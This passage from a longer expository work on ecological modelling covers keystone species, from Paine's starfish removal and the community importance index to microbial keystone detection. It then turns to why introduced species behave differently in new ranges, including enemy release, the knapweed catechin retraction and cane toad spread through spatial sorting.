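Every model described so far starts from a list of species. Nobody can measure every species in an ecosystem, so modellers tend to keep the abundant ones and drop or merge the rest. But in the Lotka-Volterra equation a species' influence depends on its effect per individual as well as its numbers, so a rare species can have a large effect. Suppose 1,000 snails each lower a mussel population's growth rate by 0.0001, and five starfish each lower it by 0.1. Together the snails lower it by 0.1 and the starfish by 0.5, but a modeller who ranked species by number would drop the starfish first.

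Choosing species by abundance tends to leave out predators. Power, Tilman and colleagues (1996) explain in *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones* that top predators usually make up little of a community's biomass but have large effects per individual. Researchers can also miss these effects in the field. A predator may seldom eat a certain prey because it has already eaten most of it, which makes a strong link between them look unimportant. Microbiologists can lose rare species before analysis because common statistical methods filter them out of the data, according to *Plant Host-Associated Mechanisms for Microbial Selection* (2019).

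### Paine's starfish

In June 1963 the ecologist Robert Paine began removing purple starfish, *Pisaster ochraceus*, from a strip of rocky shore about eight metres long and two metres high at Mukkaw Bay in Washington State. He kept the strip free of them and left the adjacent shore alone as a control. *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity* (Paine, 1966) reports that the control did not change. In the strip without starfish, acorn barnacles covered 60 to 80 per cent of the space by September. By the following June, small, fast-growing mussels and goose barnacles were crowding out the acorn barnacles.

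Starfish normally eat mussels before they can spread. Without starfish, mussels take over because they hold space on the rock better than their competitors. As the mussels advanced, most of the seaweeds lost the surfaces they grow on. Chitons and larger limpets, which graze on the rock, ran out of space and food and moved away. The number of species in the strip fell from 15 to 8. The mussels also displaced a sponge and the sea slug that feeds on it. Starfish eat neither, so no one could have predicted this effect from a list of the starfish's prey.

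A small predatory snail became 10 to 20 times denser in the cleared strip but did not make up for the loss of the starfish. The increase probably slowed the mussels but had no apparent effect on the number of species. A snail drills into one barnacle at a time and leaves the empty shell on the rock, while a starfish can pull off 20 to 60 barnacles at once. A model with a single total for predators would have treated the two as interchangeable.

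In 1969 Paine called the starfish a *keystone species*, after the stone that holds an arch together. His *Intertidal community structure* (1974) reported longer observations of the mussels, which normally form a band across the shore. Without starfish, the band's lower edge moved down 0.85 metres in five years at Mukkaw Bay and as much as 1.93 metres in three years on nearby Tatoosh Island. It did not move at the control sites.

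The original experiment had one cleared strip and no replicates. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker (2012), in *The keystone species concept*, add that Paine removed no other species for comparison, so he had only indirect evidence that removing a different animal would have mattered less. The Tatoosh Island results partly address the lack of replicates, but not the lack of a comparison species. Dayton (1971) found that drifting logs, which batter the shore, also help to keep mussels from taking all the space, so starfish are not the only cause.

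A more surprising objection, from Lafferty and Suchanek's *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment* (2016), is that Paine's counts of 15 and eight include only species that occupy space on the rock itself. Mussel beds shelter more than 300 other species, including worms, crabs and sea cucumbers. Where starfish keep the mussels away, the total is only about 45, so removing the starfish increases the diversity of the whole community. The comparison probably exaggerates the increase, because the 300 include animals that crawl among the mussels or live in the mud beneath them, while the 45 seem to include only attached species. Still, popular accounts can give the opposite impression. HHMI's educational page *Purple Sea Star* describes the system after five years as having only one species left.

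### The community importance index

Power and colleagues, a group that included Paine, defined a keystone species as one whose effect on its community is large, and disproportionately large for its abundance. To measure this, they proposed an index of *community importance*:

CI = [(t_N − t_D) / t_N] (1 / p)

- t_N is some measurable trait of the intact community, such as the number of species or the yearly growth of plants.
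- t_D is the same trait after someone has deleted the species.
- p is the species' share of biomass. Strictly, it is the species' biomass divided by that of all the other species together, which is almost the same thing for a rare species.

If a predator makes up 1 per cent of the biomass and removing it lowers the number of plant species from 100 to 60, the trait has fallen by 40 per cent, so CI = 0.4 / 0.01 = 40. A tree with p = 0.4 whose removal caused the same fall would score 1, meaning its effect was proportional to its abundance. If the trait rises after the removal, the score is negative. A keystone species has a score much greater than 1 or much less than −1.

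Because the index divides by p, very rare species can score highly for trivial effects. A microbe with a hundred-thousandth of the biomass would score 100 if its removal lowered the trait by only 0.1 per cent. Power and colleagues therefore also require the total effect to be large. By their reasoning, a virus that made wildebeest sneeze would not be a keystone species, but a distemper virus that killed lions might be. They set no threshold for either condition because they thought there was too little data. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker object that most species have a tiny share of their community's biomass, so almost any top predator could qualify. Errors in p also change the score. If the predator in the example really made up 0.5 per cent of the biomass, its score would be 80.

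The choice of trait can reverse the sign of the score. If Paine's starfish made up 1 per cent of the biomass (an invented figure), its score would be about 47 based on the fall from 15 species to eight, but about −570 based on the rise from about 45 species to 300 in the whole community. Either score would make it a keystone species, but a manager trying to protect diversity would draw opposite conclusions from the two.

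### Otters, kelp and a doubtful snail

Hunters killed sea otters along much of the North Pacific coast without expecting any effect on seaweed. Otters eat sea urchins, and urchins eat kelp, the large seaweeds that form underwater forests. Where otters disappeared, urchins overgrazed the kelp, and the species that depended on it also declined. James Estes and John Palmisano described this in 1974 after comparing places with and without otters. Quanta Magazine's *Ecologists Struggle to Get a Grip on ‘Keystone Species’* (2024) explains that ecologists had long thought plants and algae controlled food webs from the bottom up. Someone building a model on that assumption would have included the kelp but had little reason to include the otters.

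Once ecologists knew about keystone species, they could also mistake other species for them. In the 1960s, crown-of-thorns starfish multiplied on Australia's Great Barrier Reef and destroyed large areas of coral. Souvenir hunters had been collecting tritons, large snails that eat these starfish, and Paine suggested in 1969 that the tritons had been protecting the reef. But Cottee-Jones and Whittaker report that a triton eats only about one starfish a week. The first outbreak, in 1962, was not at the sites that tourists visited most. Australia protected tritons in 1969, yet further outbreaks followed in 1979, 1994 and 2003. Researchers now think that several factors were involved, including other predators and runoff from the land, whose nutrients help young starfish survive.

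### Keystones in some places and not others

Bruce Menge and colleagues tested the effect of purple starfish on mussels along the Oregon coast in the 1990s. On headlands exposed to waves, the starfish controlled the mussels as they had at Mukkaw Bay. In sheltered places, sometimes only tens of metres away, their effect was weak or absent. Few young mussels arrived there, and at one site shifting sand buried and killed the mussels low on the shore, so the starfish had little to control. The starfish is also unimportant in parts of Alaska where its preferred mussel is absent. Paine came to accept this, and his former student Mary Power told Quanta Magazine that he called the starfish "just another sea star" there.

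Predators do not always have larger effects on exposed shores. Power and colleagues list a New England snail that acts as a keystone species in calm water but not in rough water, and a Chilean snail that does the reverse. Effects can also vary from year to year. In some Californian rivers, fish strongly affect the amount of algae after winter floods but not in drought years. Sea urchins strip growing kelp where little drifting kelp reaches them, but eat the drifting kelp where it is plentiful. Foster (1990) questioned how far the results for otters and purple starfish apply to the rest of the north-east Pacific coast.

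A species may also become a keystone because others have disappeared. Flying foxes, large fruit-eating bats, spread the seeds of many trees on South Pacific islands, as large fruit-eating birds once did. Where people have wiped out those birds, the bats may be the only animals left that can carry large seeds. On Guam, where hunters had nearly eliminated the bats too, researchers sampled seeds and found none that vertebrates had dispersed. On Samoa, where bats were still common, researchers found many in similar samples.

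### A label that usually comes after the loss

*The diversity of animals identified as keystone species* (Shukla, Gaynor and colleagues, 2023) lists 230 animals that researchers had called keystone species in 157 studies. They included the cabbage butterfly and the honeybee as well as wolves and sharks. Their median body mass was 431 grams. Half of the animals affected their communities mainly by eating other organisms, and 44 per cent by altering the habitat, as beavers do.

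Shukla and colleagues accepted the original researchers' judgement and did not check whether each animal met a common standard. No such standard exists, as Menge complained to Quanta Magazine. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker give the example of the bearded goby, a fish that was labelled a keystone species for playing a "unique ecological role" off Namibia, regardless of its effect relative to its abundance. They suggest giving up on a precise definition and using the term for any species that is demonstrably important to an ecosystem. That would match how people use it, but the definition would lose its warning against judging importance by abundance. The term is still used inconsistently, according to *A microbiologist’s field guide to community ecology* (2026).

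Shukla and colleagues also found that researchers often recognised a keystone species only after it had declined or disappeared and the community had changed, which is too late to help someone planning a removal. This also biases the list of known keystone species, because people notice losses followed by dramatic changes and overlook the many species whose loss changed little.

### Can anyone identify them in advance?

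Early on, ecologists looked for traits that would identify keystone predators. One candidate was a preference for dominant prey, because purple starfish prefer to eat mussels, the strongest competitor for space. Menge and colleagues surveyed well-studied marine and freshwater communities and found this preference both in communities with keystone predators and in those without. They also checked 11 other traits of predators, prey and habitats, and none reliably separated the two groups. The simulations by Aufderheide and colleagues singled out long-lived top predators with varied diets as the species most worth measuring, which helps ecologists decide what to study but does not show which species are keystones.

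More recent attempts to identify keystone species mostly concern microbes, because researchers can sequence the DNA of a whole community at once. *Deciphering microbial interactions and detecting keystone species with co-occurrence networks* (2014) used simulated communities, in which the true keystones were known. It linked species that tended to occur together, then classified each species as a keystone or not by four measures of its position in the resulting network. The classification was correct 85 per cent of the time. Whether that is good depends on how common keystones were. If they made up 15 per cent of the species, classifying none as keystones would have been just as accurate. Oddly, keystones showed no strong pattern on four measures of position in the network of true interactions.

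*Networks as tools for defining emergent properties of microbiomes and their stability* (2024) describes how researchers studying real microbes often pick candidates by their position in such a network, then simulate removing them to see whether the network stays connected. This tests how much a species matters to the network, which may differ from how much it matters to the living community. *Top-down identification of keystone taxa in the microbiome* (Amit and Bashan, 2023) instead estimates each microbe's total influence on all the others, without reconstructing the network.

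Yang-Yu Liu and colleagues trained a deep-learning model on microbial communities from the gut, mouth, soil and coral, and used it to predict the effect of removing each species. The highest keystone score was only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu told Quanta Magazine that several microbes may do the same job, so others can replace one that disappears.

Pearl Mizrahi, Lee and colleagues tested this with living bacteria in *Structured interactions explain the absence of keystone species in synthetic microcosms* (2025). They grew 16 marine species together on eight kinds of food, then repeated each experiment 16 times, leaving out a different species each time. They found no keystone species. In 115 of the 128 cases, leaving out a species did not change which of the others survived. In 12 cases one other species appeared or disappeared, and in the remaining case two appeared.

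That result is weaker than 115 out of 128 suggests. On one of the foods, 11 of the 16 species died out even when all were present at the start, and on another at most two survived. Leaving out a species that would have died anyway is unlikely to change much. The communities also contained no predators, which are the most familiar keystone species. An earlier experiment with seven bacterial species from maize roots did find a keystone, whose absence caused five others to disappear.

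Still, the experiment exposes a problem with theories that predict many keystone species. A Lotka-Volterra model with random interaction strengths did not reproduce the small number of knock-on changes. The model matched the results better when species that suffered strongly from one neighbour also tended to suffer strongly from others. This pattern arises when species differ in how well they grow on the available food. As with the body-size rules that Iles and Novak used, realistic patterns in the interactions made the modelled community less sensitive than random interaction strengths did.

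Removing a species is still the most convincing test of its effects, but it can take a long time. When James Brown and Edward Heske kept seed-eating kangaroo rats out of plots in a North American desert, the strong effects took more than ten years to appear.

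## Why a species behaves differently in a new range

People planning an introduction usually take the growth rates and interaction strengths in their forecast from places where the species already lives. Suppose a plant population would grow at 0.5 per head per year if nothing attacked it, but insects and fungi that the model omits lower this by 0.4. Ecologists who count the plants at home will estimate the growth rate, r, as 0.1. If each plant also lowers the growth rate per head by 0.001 through crowding, the population settles at 100. In a country without those insects and fungi, r is 0.5 and the population settles at 500. More years of counting at home would not have revealed the difference, because 0.1 was the correct estimate there.

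Competition can also differ between ranges. *Escape from competition* (2011) describes identical experiments on spotted knapweed in Europe, where it is native, and in Montana. Neighbouring plants strongly reduced its growth and reproduction in Europe but had no significant effect in Montana. The experiments did not show why the effects differed, but a competition coefficient measured in Europe would have been badly wrong in Montana.

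### Enemy release

The most popular explanation for such differences is *enemy release*, in which a species benefits from leaving its predators, parasites and diseases behind. Keane and Crawley (2002), in *Exotic plant invasions and the enemy release hypothesis*, describe the hypothesis that a plant species quickly spreads and becomes more abundant in a new range because herbivores and other enemies limit it less there. For this to be right, the species must have fewer enemies than at home, suffer less damage as a result, and therefore increase its population faster. But a plant could lose ten minor pests and keep the one that does most of the harm. It could also escape much leaf damage without leaving any more offspring.

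People have often cited the successes of biological control as evidence for the whole chain, since reintroducing an enemy sometimes reduces the pest. Keane and Crawley point out that this does not test the hypothesis directly, because a control agent is also an introduced species and may have left its own enemies behind. A beetle that has escaped its parasites might suppress a weed in Australia that it never suppressed at home.

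The evidence for the first claim is good. *Release of invasive plants from fungal and viral pathogens* (Mitchell and Power, 2003) compared the recorded diseases of 473 plant species in Europe, where they are native, and in the United States, where they have become established. On average, 84 per cent fewer fungi and 24 per cent fewer viruses infected each species in the United States. Plants that had lost more of their pathogens were also more widely reported as harmful.

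UC Santa Barbara's *Researchers find invasive species are healthy species* describes a parallel study of animals by Torchin, Lafferty and Kuris. They compared the parasites of 26 species, from molluscs and crabs to birds and mammals, and found twice as many parasite species in native populations as in introduced ones. A smaller percentage of the introduced animals were also infected. One of the 26 species was the European green crab. In Europe, a parasitic barnacle castrates these crabs, and they are small and rare where the barnacle is common.

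Both comparisons probably overstate the loss. Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues (2004) note in *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?* that researchers have usually studied a species' enemies more thoroughly in its native range. Of 26 randomly chosen studies on the parasites of rats, rabbits and mosquitofish, only five came from introduced ranges. Lists for a whole native range also include enemies that were absent from the place the introduced population came from. If a plant has 30 pathogens across Europe but only ten in the valley that supplied the seed, and five of those ten reach America, the plant has lost half of its pathogens rather than five-sixths.

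### From fewer enemies to faster growth

Some species suffer less damage outside their native range. In *Why Alien Invaders Succeed*, Wolfe (2002) surveyed 86 populations of white campion, a European wildflower, and found that plants were 17 times more likely to be damaged in Europe than in North America. The 2026 review *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions* cites a comparison of 47 pairs of invasive and native plants in China that found significantly less leaf damage on the invaders.

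The largest survey found no such difference. *Global Study of Plant‐Herbivore Interactions Reveals Similar Patterns of Herbivory* (Galmán, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) used one protocol for 788 populations of 504 plant species on six continents, usually examining 60 plants in each population. Animals had eaten about 5 per cent of the tissue on both native and invasive plants. Ten of the species were surveyed in both ranges, and they showed no difference either. The survey did not cover diseases or roots. Nearly all the introduced plants were already well established, so it cannot rule out a release that lasted only a few decades.

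An introduced species' release from its enemies can be temporary, because it picks up new ones. Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues, in *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants' introduced and native ranges*, studied 124 European plants in North America. Those introduced 400 years ago had six times as many pathogens as those introduced 40 years ago. Release may last as little as 50 years, according to a meta-analysis cited in *When the novelty wears off* (Dickie, Allen and Waller, 2025). A parameter measured soon after an introduction could be accurate at the time and wrong 50 years later.

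The claim that release makes populations grow faster has the weakest support. Colautti and colleagues found 25 tests of enemy release published over about ten years, and 15 of them supported it at least in part. Most of that support came from comparing the same species in two ranges, where 11 of 12 studies agreed with the hypothesis. When researchers compared introduced plants with neighbouring natives, enemies affected the introduced plants less in only four of 13 studies, and more in another four. The second comparison matters because an invader has to outgrow its present neighbours, so escaping half its enemies gives it no advantage if the natives have just as few.

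Very few of these studies removed the enemies. One that did tested European beachgrass, which had fewer harmful nematodes in the introduced population. Sterilising the soil did not improve the grass's germination, survival or growth, so losing the nematodes had apparently made no difference. In two other cases, removing soil organisms helped the plants more in native soil than in soil from the new range. But sterilising soil also kills helpful microbes, so the difference might have arisen because the plants gained helpful microbes in the new range rather than because they lost enemies.

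Later experiments produced some better evidence. Seed-eating rodents cut the number of cheatgrass seedlings by nearly 60 per cent in western Asia, where the grass is native, but had no such effect in the Great Basin of the United States, which it has overrun. *Impotent pathogens and invasive success* reports that root-rotting microbes from the black cherry's native American soils killed at least 64 per cent more seedlings than the same kind of microbe from Europe. Neither result measures population growth, however. If most of the extra seedlings later die from crowding, there may be no more adult plants than before.

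Enemy release also seems to be a poor guide to which species become pests. Colautti and colleagues point out that every introduced species, including the many that remain scarce, should lose some enemies on the way. Mitchell and Power linked lost pathogens to reported harm, which suggests that the amount lost still matters. But in *No release for the wicked* (2015), Schultheis, Berardi and Lau followed damage on 61 plant species for three years and found that release changed over time and was not associated with invasiveness.

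Dickie and colleagues report that by 2025 there was more evidence against enemy release as a general rule than for it, although it does explain some invasions. In *Hypothesis Description*, Heger, Jeschke and colleagues now define the hypothesis as saying that reduced pressure from enemies "contributes to" invasion success, which is easier to defend than saying it is the main cause.

Dickie and colleagues think that many invaders benefit from having more enemies. A fast-growing weed can lose a lot of leaves and still spread, while supporting a large population of insects and diseases that also attack slower-growing natives. In the researchers' Lotka-Volterra model of two plants that do not compete with each other, the native coexists with its enemies until the faster-growing invader arrives. The enemies then multiply and the native population collapses, just as Santa Cruz Island's foxes declined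 when pigs fed the eagles. The model shows only that this can happen, but in some experiments, soil organisms that harmed invaders grown alone had no net effect on them, or even helped them, when natives grew alongside.

### Do plants evolve to spend less on defence?

A plant can benefit in two ways from leaving an enemy behind. If the enemy was doing serious damage, the benefit is immediate. If the plant's defences were already keeping the enemy off, the plant benefits only if those defences used substantial resources and it can now put less into them. Bernd Blossey and Rolf Nötzold proposed in 1995 that introduced plants evolve to do this, a hypothesis called *evolution of increased competitive ability*. In a range without specialist enemies, individuals that put less into defence and more into growth should leave more offspring, so after some generations plants throughout the population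 should be larger, more competitive and less well defended.

To test whether plants in a new range have evolved to grow larger by putting fewer resources into defence, researchers grow seeds from both ranges side by side, so that any remaining difference is likely to be inherited. *Novel weapons* (Callaway and Ridenour, 2004) listed six studies in favour of this hypothesis and five against. None had shown that reduced defence caused the larger size, and the larger plants weren't necessarily better competitors.

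Two studies of knapweed and its relatives tested competitive ability directly. *Evidence for evolution of increased competitive ability* compared yellow starthistle, which has overrun much of California, with a relative that has established there without becoming a serious pest. Only the starthistle competed better against grasses when its seeds came from California. This fits the prediction, but the study included only one species of each kind, so the result could be a coincidence. In *No evidence for trade-offs*, American knapweed plants competed better than European ones but were also better defended, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had become more competitive by giving up their defences.

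A newer version of the idea predicts that introduced plants reduce their defences against specialists but strengthen those against generalists, which they still meet. *Joining the locals*, published in 2025, reports that invaders' leaf defences shifted towards those of their native neighbours. This suggests that the invaders were adapting to local conditions rather than simply reducing their defences. Dickie and colleagues describe the evidence for the original hypothesis as mixed, much as it was in 2004.

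### Old neighbours and new ones

A species can also do better in a new range because the species already there have never encountered it before. Ragan Callaway noticed that diffuse knapweed, a close relative of spotted knapweed, was displacing grasses in North America but grew among similar grasses in the Caucasus without taking over. It covered less than 1 per cent of the ground at the study site there.

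Callaway and Aschehoug (2000), in *Invasive plants versus their new and old neighbors*, collected seeds of knapweed and three local grasses in the Caucasus. They matched each grass with a close relative of similar size from Montana. They grew every species in sand, alone and with knapweed. Knapweed reduced the weight of the Caucasian grasses by 50 per cent and of the Montana grasses by 86 per cent. The Caucasian grasses as a group also reduced knapweed's growth, while the Montana grasses had no significant effect on it.

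Callaway and Aschehoug mixed activated carbon into some of the sand to test whether chemicals from knapweed's roots were responsible. Carbon binds many organic molecules, so it should weaken a root poison without much changing competition for water and nutrients. It significantly improved the growth of two of the three Montana grasses beside knapweed but did not help the Caucasian grasses. The explanation, which Callaway and Ridenour called the *novel weapons hypothesis*, is that plants which have lived beside an invader for many generations have evolved to tolerate its chemicals, but plants in the new range have not. Australian predators similarly had not evolved to tolerate toad poison.

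Poison explained only part of knapweed's effect. Knapweed also reduced phosphorus uptake in the Montana grasses but not in the Caucasian ones, and adding carbon did not change this reduction. Ridenour and Callaway, in *The relative importance of allelopathy in interference*, had run a similar test with spotted knapweed and Idaho fescue, a native grass. The fescue grew 85 per cent larger when the sand contained carbon, yet knapweed still outgrew it. Tests in sand can also overstate the effect of a root poison. *Taking Ecological Function Seriously* explains that soil can bind a chemical, and soil microbes can break it down, before it reaches another plant.

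Results for garlic mustard, a European herb that invades American forests, only partly fit the hypothesis. As predicted, plants from American populations prevented many seeds of an American wildflower from germinating but did not affect a related European species. Plants from European populations inhibited both species about equally, although the European species should have been adapted to them.

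### The catechin dispute

In 2002 Harsh Bais, Jorge Vivanco and colleagues at Colorado State University announced that spotted knapweed's weapon was (−)-catechin, a compound released by its roots. The next year Bais, Vepachedu, Callaway and colleagues reported in *Science* (*Allelopathy and exotic plant invasion*) that catechin stopped native plants from germinating and growing at concentrations found in field soil. The *New York Times* covered the finding, and a company licensed one of the group's compounds as a herbicide.

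Later studies did not support the reported field concentrations. Blair, Nissen and colleagues (2006) found that catechin could break down rapidly, depending on soil moisture, and doubted that it explained knapweed's success. In 2007 a larger study, co-written by Vivanco, found that high concentrations rarely occurred in knapweed soil. It also found catechin in blanks, control samples that should have contained none.

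Two years later Tiffany Weir and Vivanco retracted *Intraspecific and Interspecific Interactions Mediated by a Phytotoxin*, which they had published with Bais in 2003. They no longer trusted that the catechin they had measured came from the plants. Some of the catechin they had bought also contained 2,4-D, a common weedkiller, so they called the results on toxicity and germination "meaningless".

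Retraction Watch's *NSF investigation of high-profile plant retractions ends in two debarments* (2015) reports that the university concluded that Bais had intentionally fabricated and falsified data, and that Vivanco had been complicit by capitalising on the results after learning they were false. The US National Science Foundation debarred both men in 2014 and shortened the debarments after an appeal. Bais denied the allegations, cited wording in the foundation's decision that his misconduct was not intentional, and said that at least 20 other papers had shown that catechin is toxic and that knapweed secretes it. Vivanco said that he had cooperated fully. Retraction Watch counted six retractions by the pair, and the *Science* paper received a correction.

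Other researchers continued to find that catechin could harm plants. *Root exudate is allelopathic in invaded community but not in native community* (2009), a field study in both ranges, found that it harmed plants in the invaded community but not in knapweed's native one. This is evidence that sensitivity differs between the ranges, but it does not show that knapweed releases enough catechin to harm its neighbours. In *The case against (-)-catechin involvement in allelopathy of Centaurea stoebe (spotted knapweed)*, Duke, Dayan and colleagues (2009) argued that proof would require showing that the plant releases the compound and that a harmful dose moves through the soil to a neighbour. They concluded that the evidence did not support catechin as knapweed's novel weapon.

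The 2000 experiment does not depend on any of this work, because it used a different knapweed and did not identify a chemical. Its finding that the same invader suppresses new neighbours more than old ones could be right even if catechin plays no part in the effect.

### Does a species keep its climate?

When researchers search for a control agent in places with a suitable climate, or map where an invader might live, they assume that the climates a species occupies at home are the ones it can tolerate. But a plant that is absent from wet districts at home because a fungus kills it there could thrive in a wet country that lacks the fungus.

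In 2012 Blaise Petitpierre and colleagues tested whether 50 plant species that had invaded new continents occupied the same climates there as in their native ranges. They considered only climates found in both ranges. Fewer than 15 per cent of the species had more than a tenth of their new distribution outside the climates they occupied at home, so the researchers concluded that substantial shifts are rare.

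Comparing only shared climates makes it easier to tell whether the species has changed, since a plant cannot grow at home in a climate that is absent there. But it leaves out some of the cases forecasters most need to know about. In 2018 Daniel Atwater and colleagues examined 815 plant species introduced across five continents and found shifts in 65 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the measure. The shifts generally reflected differences in the climates available on each continent, and were largest in long-lived and cultivated plants.

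Researchers disagree partly because they define a shift differently. A plant that has so far reached only the warmest part of its potential new range occupies a different set of climates from before, but it still grows only in climates found in its native range. In 2020 Chunlong Liu and colleagues combined results for 434 invasive plant and animal species from 86 studies, most of which had concluded that species do not stay within their native climates. When Liu and colleagues applied the same measures to every species, they found very little expansion into climates that the species had not occupied at home. For most species, then, the native climate is a reasonable guide to where they could live, but not to whether they will be as scarce there as they were at home.

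## Evolution after release

The generalised Lotka-Volterra equation treats the growth rate r and every interaction strength as constants. Each is an average over individuals that differ, and some of those differences are inherited. If individuals with one version of a trait leave more offspring, or leave them in different places, the average shifts with each generation. The forecast could therefore get steadily worse even if ecologists measured every parameter perfectly on the day of a release.

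Animal breeders estimate such a shift by multiplying a trait's *heritability* (roughly the share of its variation that offspring inherit) by how much the parents differ from their generation's average. Suppose toads breed once a year, the heritability of the distance they travel is 0.2, and the toads that breed at the edge of an invasion travel 12 per cent farther than average. Their offspring will then travel 2.4 per cent farther than average. That change is too small to notice after a year or two, but over 70 years it compounds to a fivefold increase.

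### How fast an invasion should spread

The standard model of spread goes back to Ronald Fisher in 1937 and John Skellam in 1951. It assumes that animals wander at random across uniform country, and the front then advances at a constant speed:

v = 2√(rD)

- v is the speed of the front, in kilometres per year.
- r is the growth rate from the Lotka-Volterra equation, per year.
- D is the *diffusion coefficient*, in square kilometres per year, which measures how quickly wandering animals spread out. After t years, the average squared distance of an animal from its starting point is 4Dt.

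Just ahead of the front, the animals are too sparse to crowd one another, so their density n follows ∂n/∂t = rn + D ∂²n/∂x². If the density falls off with distance as e^(−k(x − vt)), the equation gives the front's speed as v = r/k + Dk. The lowest possible speed is 2√(rD), at k = √(r/D), and a population that starts in a limited area settles at that speed.

Rearranging the formula gives D = v²/(4r). If r is 1, D must be 25 for a front to move at 10 kilometres a year, and 625 for it to move at 50. A fivefold rise in speed at constant r therefore requires a 25-fold rise in D.

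Cane toads sped up by about that much. In *A Toad More Traveled*, Urban, Phillips and colleagues (2008) mapped 1,911 dated toad records and estimated that the front first moved along the east coast at 10 to 15 kilometres a year. The front later reached 60 kilometres a year in the west of the Northern Territory. D would have had to rise 16-fold to 36-fold, depending on the starting speed. A 1985 forecast that assumed a constant speed predicted that toads would reach the western Northern Territory in 2027, but they arrived in 2006.

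The diffusion coefficient D depends on the square of the distance moved, so a 25-fold rise requires toads to move only five times as far. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads and found an even larger increase, from about 20 metres per day to 200, as toads crossed tropical Australia.

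Longer moves can't explain the speed by themselves. A toad that moved 200 metres every night in a new random direction would have a D of about 3.7. Even if the population multiplied 50-fold every year, the front would advance less than 8 kilometres a year. But toads at the tropical front tend to keep moving in the same direction night after night, which takes them much farther than moving at random would.

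The population growth rate, r, may have risen too. *The evolution of growth rates on an expanding range edge* (2009) reports that tadpoles and young toads from the front grow about 30 per cent faster than those from old populations, so they should breed sooner. If r had also risen by 30 per cent, D would need to rise 19-fold rather than 25-fold to increase the speed fivefold. The 30 per cent rise in r is only illustrative, because faster growth in individual toads does not necessarily speed up population growth by the same percentage.

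The speeds alone do not show that the toads evolved, because differences in environment could also explain them. Toads spread faster where it was hot and low-lying, with more roads and more places to breed, and a statistical model based on such conditions accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in speed. The invasion slowed as it moved south into cooler country and inland into drier country. Urban and colleagues point out that if evolution were the only cause, every edge of the invasion should have sped up. Their data could not separate the two explanations.

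### The fastest toads meet at the front

Toads can evolve to disperse faster even if fast toads survive no better and have no more young than slow ones. Only the toads that travel farthest in each generation reach the front. They breed with each other because the slower toads are behind them, and some of their offspring inherit fast-moving traits from both parents. The fastest of these offspring form the next front. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011) call this *spatial sorting* in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, and compare it to a race between rowing boats with randomly chosen crews. If the organisers periodically stop the race and swap rowers between neighbouring boats, good rowers end up together in the leading boats.

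A simulation tested the idea using animals whose tendency to disperse had no effect on how many offspring they had. After 500 generations in a fixed area, the genes for dispersal showed no consistent change. After 100 generations of expansion, genes for high dispersal were common at the front.

Ordinary natural selection could produce the same pattern, since toads that arrive first have less competition for food. The little evidence on this point favours sorting. Toads that disperse a lot die more often, and the traits that help them travel also cause spinal injuries. But nobody had measured how many offspring fast and slow toads produce at the front, which would be the direct test.

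Leg length was the first trait researchers linked to the toads' acceleration. Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads*, found that longer-legged toads moved faster and reached new areas first, and that toads at the front had longer legs than toads in old populations. Leg length explained only 34 per cent of the variation in how far toads moved and 11 per cent of the variation in their order of arrival, according to *Welcome, toad overlords* (2006), a blog post that reprints the paper's captions.

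The pattern in leg length along the invasion route is also less simple than it first appeared. Relative to body size, legs are shortest in populations that are 11 to 20 years old, and among males they are longest in the oldest populations. Endurance may matter more than leg length. Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues, in *Locomotor performance in an invasive species*, found that toads from the invasion front had greater endurance than toads from a long-colonised area but were no faster.

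### Testing whether the change is inherited

Toads at the invasion front might travel farther only because of the terrain they live in or the ponds they grew up in. Researchers can check this with a *common-garden test*, which compares animals from different places under the same conditions. Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2008) ran one in *Reid's paradox revisited* and found that toads dispersed more the farther their home population was from the point of introduction.

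Breeding the toads is a stronger test because it also removes differences in upbringing. In *Evolutionarily accelerated invasions*, Phillips, Brown and Shine (2010) report that the offspring of toads from the invasion front dispersed faster than those of toads from the core of the range. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* reports that captive-bred toads also inherit their parents' tendency to travel in straight lines.

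These tests did not rule out that the old populations had slowed down while the front toads stayed the same. The radio-tracking survey made this unlikely, because toads in French Guiana, part of their native range, move about as little as toads in the parts of Australia they colonized long ago. Toads in Hawaii, where they had no continent to spread across, also move little.

The evidence that toads evolved to disperse faster is strong. It is still unclear how much of the fivefold increase comes from evolution and how much from the tropical climate. According to the 2008 common-garden study, greater dispersal accounts for only part of the increase.

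### Where will the toads stop?

Forecasters also had to revise their maps of the toads' final range. Models based on the climate of the native range suggested the invasion was nearly over. Urban, Phillips and colleagues (2007), in *The cane toad's (Chaunus [Bufo] marinus) increasing ability to invade Australia*, based their model instead on where toads already lived in Australia. They forecast a potential range almost twice the size of the current one and three times the size of projections from the native range. They thought the toads might have evolved to tolerate more extreme conditions, or might be living in conditions that other species had kept them out of in their native range.

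In *Modelling species distributions without using species distributions*, Kearney, Phillips and colleagues made a forecast without any records of where toads live. They measured how fast toads hop at different temperatures, then calculated the body temperature of a 150-gram toad for each hour of the night across Australia and where ponds would hold water long enough for tadpoles to develop. In this model, adult toads could not be active at all in most of Victoria and in other parts of the far south, some of which the 2007 forecast had included. Kearney and colleagues argue that the statistical model went wrong there because it extrapolated to combinations of climate conditions that no Australian toad had yet experienced.

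Cane toads may have reached their current range in Australia without any change in the climates they tolerate. Consistent with this, *Realized niche shift during a global biological invasion* (Tingley, Vallinoto and colleagues, 2014) concludes that Australian toads behind the invasion front largely fill the range their physiology allows. On this view, forecasts based on the toads' native range were too small because other species restrict them there.

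The physiological model also predicted speed well. It predicted that toads near the north-western front could move 60 to 65 kilometres a year, and researchers had observed 30 to 78. But its estimate of how much toads move came from tracking Australian toads some 70 years after their arrival, so the estimate already included the effects of any evolution since then. Measurements of the original toads from Hawaii would probably have led the model to predict a much lower speed.

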